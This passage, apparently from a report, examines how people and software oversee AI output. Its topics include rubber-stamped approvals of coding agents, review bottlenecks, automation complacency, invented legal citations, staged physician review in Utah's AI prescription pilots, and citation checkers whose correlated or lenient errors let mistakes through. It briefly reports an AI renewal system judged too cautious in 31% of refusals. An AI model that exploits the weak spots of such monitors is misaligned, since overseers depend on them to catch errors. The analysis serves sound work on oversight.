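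People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that beginners approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

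That is plausible, but the experienced users were also heavy users, who may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

The interruptions also don't show how many errors people caught. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause and found that people supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they added context or corrected something in about 3% of turns, but the number of mistakes they missed is unknown.

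Some of these corrections may have been incidental. A programmer who glances at the screen to see whether the agent has finished might notice that it is editing the wrong file. Automatic approval removes the prompts, but a programmer who keeps watching can still notice such mistakes. Programmers are less likely to keep watching during the longest turns. By early January 2026, the top 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, though the median was about 45 seconds.

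Anthropic also examined how other companies' software uses its models. It found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. People seem to supervise less closely where mistakes are probably harder to spot, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. The figures are based on Claude's judgments of individual requests, so they can miss later reviews, and they can't show whether people read approval requests before accepting them.

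Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people approve 93% of permission requests. A high approval rate does not necessarily mean that people are careless. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, someone who reads everything and refuses only those ten approves 99%, while someone who refuses 70 at random approves 93% and stops, on average, fewer than one of the ten. A company could learn more about how carefully people review requests by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that they ought to refuse.

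Willison thinks "confirmation fatigue is real" and doesn't expect people to behave safely if they have to click "OK" every few steps. One response is to ask less often. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has a model screen the riskier actions first, and users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in this mode. People may read a rare prompt more carefully, but they would still have to recognize the problem from the prompt, and the name of the invented package react-codeshift looked right even to programmers.

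### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Programmers routinely reviewed one another's changes long before AI, so code is a good place to see what happens when there is more to review. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. The figure was 25% in October 2024.

According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Steering offers more chances to notice something by accident than reviewing does. A programmer who guides an agent through a change may have to look at the surrounding code and could discover that an old comment is wrong, whereas a reviewer mainly sees the lines that changed. But "steer" could mean typing one short instruction, so we can't infer from the 88% figure how much code people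 read.

Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms, which found that coding agents greatly increased the amount of code written but not the amount of software shipped. The French report *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* adds that review requests nearly doubled, review times rose by 49%, and the extra reviewing used up all the time saved in writing code.

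If reviewers spent 49% longer reading each request, their total reading time almost tripled. The 49% increase could also come from requests waiting longer in a queue, in which case reviewers may have read each one with the same care as before, or less.

The bottleneck is mildly reassuring, though, because it suggests that reviewers have held up the extra code, at least so far, rather than letting it into products unread. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, also calls review the next bottleneck, and a manager who sees it that way may press reviewers to go faster. Science may face the same pressure. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) asks how researchers will validate a large influx of AI-generated ideas and keep peer review working.

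### Automation complacency

Even with enough time, people tend to watch a reliable system less closely, which psychologists call automation complacency. Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on industrial control rooms. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask that same operator to watch for the automation's failures. But people can't pay attention to something that hardly ever changes for more than about half an hour. They also get out of practice, so they are less able to take over when they need to.

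Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. They also discussed automation bias, in which people follow a system's wrong advice or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

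Checking a reliable system less closely is partly sensible. A reviewer who has found no errors in 200 estimates has good reason to work on something else. Checking less becomes a mistake when the harm from a missed error would far outweigh the time saved, as it might with a prescription.

Similar failures appear with language models. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Solving it required combining spreadsheet figures with interview notes. About 84% of the consultants working without AI found the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those using GPT-4. GPT-4 users who had received a short introduction to using the model did no better than those who hadn't.

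These consultants had the interview notes in front of them. Access is therefore not enough if a convincing answer gives people little reason to read the source closely.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases using recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, while the others scored about 85%. If the errors made no difference to the other three cases, the gap on the three with errors was about 23 points.

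Both experiments assigned people a problem, so neither shows what people would notice while using a source for their own purposes. Complacency may be less of a problem in that case, because someone who needs a figure from a page will read at least part of the page whether or not they expect an error, though they may pay no attention to the date.

### Court filings with invented citations

In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. That inquiry should catch invented citations, because the lawyer can usually find out in a few minutes whether a cited case exists.

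The best-known failure of human review occurred in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In 2023, the passenger's lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT answered yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases. LoDuca saw a finished text and trusted Schwartz, much as an agent relies on the previous agent's output. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

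The airline's lawyers discovered the problem because they could not find the cases. They needed to read the decisions to argue against them, so this was probably incidental verification at first. It worked unusually well because lawyers must answer the other side's arguments and benefit from reporting mistakes in them.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which courts dealt with AI-invented material, mostly citations. It lists more than 1,000 from around the world. Many involve people without a lawyer, who may not know how to look up a case. The database omits invented citations that nobody noticed or that a court ignored, as well as filings that somebody checked properly. So it shows that the problem is widespread, but not how often lawyers skip the check.

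A tired reviewer can read an estimate carefully and still miss a wrong duty, but searching for a nonexistent case usually reveals that something is wrong. Most of these filings therefore suggest that nobody looked up the cases. Making sure that somebody opens every cited case would help more than further training in spotting suspicious text.

### Staged review in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets Nolla Health's AI system issue initial prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and use a phone to scan their face from five angles. The system can prescribe only pre-approved topical treatments, and it does not treat severe acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The table follows the company's description, as quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*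 (2026).

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of each month's prescriptions, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

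ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different schedule, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly reviews in the third. Both accounts describe the same main change, from approval beforehand to review afterwards and then to review of only a sample.

To advance to the next stage, the system must reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. Zero events among 100 patients would be only modest evidence of safety, because even if 3% of patients had such events, the chance of seeing none in the first 100 would be about 5%. With 500 patients, the chance of seeing none would be about 5% if the rate were 0.6%.

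Agreement can also be misleading because the two physicians, although they work independently of each other, are approving a prescription that the AI has already written. The automation bias found in Qazi's experiment could therefore raise the agreement rate. A better test would have some physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

At an ordinary appointment, a dermatologist who sees a patient about acne may also spot a changing mole on the patient's neck. A physician reviewing a Nolla case presumably has the face scan and the questionnaire, and could notice a mole on the cheek but not one on the back. The company hopes the app will free dermatologists to spend more time on people at risk of skin cancer, but that would mostly help patients whose risk is already known. However, many people who use the app might never have seen a dermatologist for their acne, so not every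 prescription replaces a visit.

### What a sample can catch

In the third stage, whether a physician sees an error depends mostly on how common it is. Suppose the reviewer samples a share q of cases and the system makes k errors of one kind in a month. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for readers' reports:

chance that the sample contains at least one error = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

The table uses made-up values for k, and the 10% row matches the share in Nolla's plan.

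| Share sampled (q) | Rare error, k = 2 a month | Common error, k = 40 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 10% | 87% |
| 10% | 19% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 36% | more than 99.9% |

A 10% sample almost always contains a common error, usually several times, which makes a pattern easier to see. It misses the rare error, which occurs twice a month, in about four months out of five. The pilot lasts a year and the first two stages take at least twelve weeks, which leaves at most about nine months of sampling. The rare error would occur 18 times in nine months, and the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%.

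A reviewer may miss an error even when it is in the sample. If the physician recognizes half of the errors, a 10% sample catches as many errors as a 5% sample with a perfect reviewer. The chance of catching the rare error at least once in nine months then falls from 85% to about 60%, and most of the affected patients would already have received the wrong prescription.

The calculation applies only to errors that cause no obvious trouble. A cream that causes a rash should prompt a review anyway, because physicians look at every reported side effect. Sampling matters most for mistakes such as prescribing an acne treatment that does nothing because the patient's rash isn't acne.

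### Why planned review can do better

The best argument for relying on planned review is that accidental noticing was never very reliable. With the earlier model's made-up values, and before any cut in visits, the chance that at least one reader reported an error was about 55% for an audience of 10,000 and 0.8% for an audience of 100. One assigned reviewer who recognizes half of all errors, and reports every error they recognize, has a 50% chance of catching a particular error in a single reading. If that reviewer reads only one document in ten, the chance falls to 5%, which is still well above that of the smaller audience.

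Planned review could easily improve on incidental checking by readers when a report has few of them. A written standard can also direct reviewers to things that readers overlook, such as the date on every cited page. Planned review has less of an advantage for errors outside the standard, which readers might notice by chance.

Planned review also leaves a record that people can learn from, whereas no comparable record exists of what doctors and pharmacists notice by chance. An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI system from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the plan called for physicians to review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results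 the company published after five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They thought 31% of its decisions not to renew were too cautious.

The record's reliability depends on how it was collected. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, although the state has since begun an independent review. The company reports that at least one of two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. But the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so this second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If the second physician had also reviewed a sample of the approved renewals, the results would have indicated roughly how many errors the first one missed.

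## Automatic checks, source records and links that people follow

Reviewers can read only part of what agents produce, but software can compare every claim with its source and record where each figure came from. Designers can also make sources easier to see and open. Each measure restores a different part of what people used to get from visiting the source page.

### How a citation checker works

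A citation checker is a program that tests whether a cited page supports the claim attached to it.

1. The program splits the text into single claims. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, give the example of advice to call your provider because a charge may be reversible and other people have disputed it successfully. That sentence makes three claims, and a page might support only one of them.
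2. The program fetches the cited page, or several pages if the answer doesn't tie each claim to one.
3. A model compares the claim with the text of the page and labels it as supported or not. The instructions that Xu and colleagues gave their model also asked for the key phrase behind each label, so that a person could look it up.

Each step can fail. *GANDR* (2026) tested a checker for legal answers against two people with legal training. The checker flagged 87.5% of the claims they thought needed attention, and about 80% of its flags were justified. But the two people judged only claims the checker had already split out, so the test could not count claims lost in the first step. In the audit of AI Overviews, the model lost about one fact in six in that step. A checker with both weaknesses would catch about 73% of the problems (5/6 × 0.875).

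The second step matters because support for a claim can be anywhere on a page. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that a program that reads only the beginning of a long passage can report several times as many unsupported citations as there really are.

### How often checkers are wrong

Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same cited answers from AI research agents. The checkers counted between about 3% and 18% of the citations as unsupported. Goo and colleagues also ran the checkers on 208 scientific claims that people had already labeled.

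| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% |

The checkers differ mostly in how strict they are. When Goo and colleagues set three of them to catch the same share of bad citations, the three were about equally good at telling good citations from bad ones. The false-alarm rates must also be lower on ordinary answers, because DeBERTa-NLI flagged at most 18% of all the agents' citations.

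Users can choose how strict a checker should be. Goo and colleagues adjusted one until it caught 90% of the bad citations in a practice set, which were easy to reject because they paired claims with other passages from the same paper. At that setting, the checker flagged only 3% to 6% of the sentences that two research agents had cited. It also caught only 37% of the bad citations among claims that people had labeled, where the passage was usually on the right topic but didn't support the claim, as with a page about the previous year's Oscars.

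Newer models seem to do better. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) had three models check 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. One person then labeled 101 of the claims and found 46 unsupported. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of these, GPT-5.2 missed one, and Grok 4.1 Fast missed seven. Each model wrongly flagged at most five of the other 55.

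However, misses by Gemini 3 Flash are hard to detect in this sample because it had passed only about 50 of the 101 claims. If 2% of the claims it passes are unsupported, there is still a 36% chance of finding none in 50. At that rate, it might flag 50 out of 1,000 claims and miss 19 unsupported ones among the 950 it passed.

The three models also disagreed about the full set, estimating the unsupported share at between 3.7% and 18.7%. Xu and colleagues used a version of Grok 4.1 Fast, the most lenient of the three, so their figure of 11% for AI Overviews may be too low. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) also found a model more lenient than human researchers. The model and 15 researchers agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the researcher had not.

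Even a perfect citation checker would test only whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so it would accept the hotel's wrong ferry time. When Goo and colleagues tried theirs on 843 medical questions, its verdicts matched the studies' yes-or-no conclusions hardly more often than chance. They expected this, since the program only compares one text with another.

### Why a second model may add little

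One remedy is to add a second checker. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors independently, both miss only 4%. But if their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is what independence would give, and the second is the extra overlap. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The second checker then removes two-fifths of the first one's misses, where an independent one would remove four-fifths.

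Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how correlated errors were among models judging which of two answers was better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to what a citation checker does. The table shows the formula's results using the correlations from both papers.

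| Pair of models | Error correlation | Both miss, if each misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4% |
| A leading model and a small open-weight one | 0.07 | 5% |
| Two of Kohli's nine | 0.39 | 10% |
| Two of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 13% |
| Identical | 1 | 20% |

The second row looks better than it is, because the small models were wrong about a third of the time. Adding them to a panel of leading models gave more independent evidence, but the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote among only the three models in the fourth row. Different companies built those three models, so using several suppliers doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

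Kohli calculates that nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 provide about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would be expected to be right almost 100% of the time. The test may exaggerate the problem because it deliberately included many items on which 100 human readers had disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may have been defensible readings.

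Models' errors also overlap on tests with a clearer right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models overlapped more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4%.

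None of these studies measured the correlation between two citation checkers, but a direct test of reviewing found a modest gain from a second model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 150 errors planted in AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one with a review by another company's model raised the share to 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song left out one same-model run because its records might not have been the model's unedited output.

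Models can be less reliable when checking their own answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a test on questions about medical images, every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even though it wasn't told which model had written them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that wrong answers from stronger models contain fewer obvious flaws, such as self-contradictions, and get past checkers more often.

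Still, a model can correct itself if it gets new information. *VeriHarness* (2026) notes that a checker can search or recalculate to settle a single doubtful value that the writing model had no particular reason to look up. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a small test, models corrected all 33 of their unsupported claims when given evidence against them, and changed none after a reply that contained no information. This matches the experiments on chains of agents, where access to evidence seemed to matter more than the number of agents. A company that can afford a second check would probably gain more by having the checker open the source than by choosing a different model.

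### A proof that a computer can check

Automatic checking can be enough when a computer can test every part of a claim. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, verifies that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It tests each step the same way whoever wrote it, so readers don't have to trust the model. The day after the release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann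 Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed it.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that whenever the zeta function ζ(s) equals zero, either s is a negative even number or its real part is ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so mathematicians could compare the proof's conclusion with a statement that people had written more than a year earlier.

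The claim "The duty on imported bicycles is 6%" can't be proved by logic from agreed starting points. Somebody has to find out what the government decided. The claim also omits the country, the type of bicycle and the date, and unlike a valid proof, it can become false next month.

Automatic proofs can verify only part of a software system. Amazon's cloud business uses the Lean language to prove security properties of Cedar, a system for controlling who may do what, according to Lean's website. The proofs are about a model of Cedar, so the engineers also test that model against the code that customers use. Similarly, a program can fully verify whether a growth rate in a financial report follows from two given figures, but confirming that they are the right figures requires checking the source.

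### Records that travel with a claim

A provenance record is data attached to a claim that shows which source the claim came from and what was done to it. Singh and Pawar's agents passed on text without one, so the analyst and writer could not see that the figure for Boeing's costs was wrong. A record for the correct figure might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Cost of goods sold fell 4.0% to $63.1 billion |
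| Source address | Web address of the annual report, page 54 |
| Quoted passage | The row for costs, with both years' figures and the column headings |
| Retrieved | March 3, 2026, 10:14 a.m., with a fingerprint of the file |
| Calculation | 63.1 ÷ 65.7 − 1 = −4.0% |
| Written by | Analyst agent, from the researcher agent's table |

The $63.1 billion comes from Singh and Pawar's example, and the $65.7 billion follows from the growth rate in that example. The other details are made up. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, so a different code later would show that the file has changed.

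A simple program can test this record at each handoff. It can check that both figures appear in the quoted passage, check that the passage appears in the file, and repeat the calculation. If an agent changed the cost to $71.2 billion, the first check would fail. Singh and Pawar's gates needed somebody to supply the right values, but here they come from the quoted row.

The record can also show a reader that an answer relies on an old copy of a page. If the hotel and the travel blog had both recorded where they got the ferry time, a program could have traced the blog's time back to the hotel's page and counted the two as one source.

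But a record proves only where a claim came from. All three tests still pass if the researcher agent quotes the row for the wrong company or year, or if it accurately quotes an incorrect timetable.

An ordinary citation is also an unreliable record of where a claim came from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study by van Dort and Heuss, who found that a model's decision to cite a passage is separate from whether the statement came from that passage. A model may write something it learned in training and then attach a page that looks relevant. When a passage doesn't support a claim, Goo and colleagues' system searches the other retrieved passages for one that does and moves the link there. The reader gets a more useful link, but it no longer shows where the claim came from. Having the search tool log the address and time when it fetches the page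 would be safer than having the model fill them in afterwards.

### Tests for each subtask

Agents can also pass on named values instead of paragraphs. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VERIMAP, a system in which a planning model divides a task into subtasks and names every value that one agent will hand to another. The planner also writes the tests that each output must pass. Some are short programs, while others are instructions for a model, which suit summaries and other free text. If an output fails any test, the agent tries again. After three failed attempts, the planner makes a new plan.

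The table compares VERIMAP with two similar systems, one without checks and one in which a model checks each output against the agent's instructions.

| Task | No checks | General check | Tests from the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that draw on several news articles | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Difficult programming tasks | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

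The planner's tests helped most in programming and mathematics, where many of them could be written as programs. On the news questions, which most resemble looking something up, nearly all the tests were instructions for a model, and they hardly improved on the general check. With two other planning models, the tests did at least ten points worse than the general check on those questions.

VERIMAP gave wrong answers to 21.8% of the news questions, and its tests had accepted a wrong answer on 21.2%. The other figures suggest that the second rate is also a share of all questions. If so, most of the remaining errors had passed the tests. A system that retries until its tests pass is left mainly with errors the tests can't detect, so passing the tests is weak evidence that a particular answer is right.

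### Making sources easier to check

Readers might check more if it took less effort. Ouyang and Narechania found that all nine AI systems in their study placed references within the answer, and seven showed a preview when the user held the mouse over a reference. Few of the students opened a preview, and printing the relevant passage beside the claim would save readers even that small effort.

*Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that breaks scientific answers into claims and collects passages that support or contradict each one. It also marks whether a passage reports a paper's own findings or repeats someone else's. A reader could then see, for example, that three apparent confirmations all repeat the same earlier study.

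The reference links in Li and Aral's experiment encouraged some checking but raised trust even when the links were made up, so a design that encourages some readers to check may make others too confident. Counting the planted errors that readers find would be a better measure of success than counting clicks, which don't show that anyone noticed a mistake.

Agarwal and Sen suggest making source links much more prominent, especially since overviews at the top of the page cause nearly all of the lost clicks. On searches with an overview, cited links get about 8% of the clicks, or roughly 0.03 clicks per search, while the overview removes about 0.25 clicks per search. Cited links would need to get about nine times as many clicks as they do now to replace the lost visits.

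Showing the source passage beside a claim restores less incidental checking than a visit to the source does. Readers could catch a misquotation or a figure attached to the wrong group, but they would not see the note at the top of the newspaper's page about the new bicycle duty unless the designer had also chosen to display dates and correction notices.

### What opting out does

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has proposed giving publishers more control over whether Google can use their content in AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen think this control is valuable because publishers should have a say in how others use their work, but they argue that opting out does not restore visits. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can still write an overview from other pages, and the overview still reduces clicks to every site below it. The newspaper also loses the few visits that a citation would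 have brought, and it may worry that opting out could affect its place in the ordinary search results.

The result could be different if most publishers on a subject opted out together. Google might then have too little material for an overview, and readers would return to the ordinary results. Or Google might write an overview from the remaining pages. If the customs authority withdrew its notice but an old news article stayed available, the overview would be more likely to give the old duty. Agarwal and Sen warn that answers may get worse if high-quality publishers withhold their work.

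Paying publishers a fee for each citation, or for a license, could also help them keep their fact-checkers, which would support deliberate verification. It would not bring back readers who might notice a mistake, and small publishers have less power to negotiate a deal.

### What each measure would catch

The measures can be tried on errors from earlier in this account. The entries are judgments about how each would probably work.

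| Error | Citation checker | Provenance record | Passage beside the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's costs given as $71.2 billion | Flags it, if it has the filing | Fails the first test | Shows the right figure |
| Old 6% duty, with the new rate in a note on the same page | Flags it only if it connects the note with the claim | Passes | Shows 6% unless it includes the note |
| Oscars ending time from a page about 2025 | May pass it, as in the audit, where the label was "vague" | Passes, but identifies the page | Shows the mistake only if the passage gives the year |
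| Ferry at 9:40, as the hotel's page says | Passes | Passes | Shows 9:40 |

These methods burden different people. A citation checker makes readers wait for the answer, because it has to read the cited pages first. The delay hardly matters for a report that an agent writes overnight, but it matters for a search result that people expect in a second or two. A provenance record makes each handoff longer, and somebody has to build and maintain the system. VERIMAP's tests were cheap by comparison, adding about a tenth of a cent per task.

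False alarms waste readers' time and attention. An average AI Overview makes 13 claims, of which 1.4 are unsupported. If a checker wrongly flagged 5% of the supported claims, it would raise about 0.6 false alarms per overview. Even if it also caught every unsupported claim, nearly a third of its warnings would be mistaken, and readers might start to ignore them. Links and passages don't cause such false alarms, but they work only if people look at them. Opening all eight pages that a typical overview cites would take several minutes, which defeats the purpose of a quick answer.

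None of these measures replaces a person noticing something that nobody thought to test for. While looking up the duty, the shop owner might see a notice that one of the bicycles in stock has a faulty brake. A program that checks the 6% figure would not report the brake, and no one would have included it in a provenance record for the duty.

The closest substitute would be a model that reads the whole page and reports anything that might matter to the owner. Models can read far more pages than people can, and the owner could tell the model what the shop sells. Song's reviewers had a similarly open task, but they were looking for errors in one document, and even the mixed pair missed more than four in ten of them. It is unknown how often a model would mention the faulty brake, or how many irrelevant warnings it would also give.

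Software could also help get sources corrected. In the audit of AI Overviews, the cited pages contradicted one another on 1,367 claims, which suggests that some of those pages were wrong or out of date. A checker that finds such a conflict could flag the answer and also write to the publishers, which very few readers ever did. But a small newspaper might receive hundreds of automatic messages about pages that were correct, and someone there would still have to read them.
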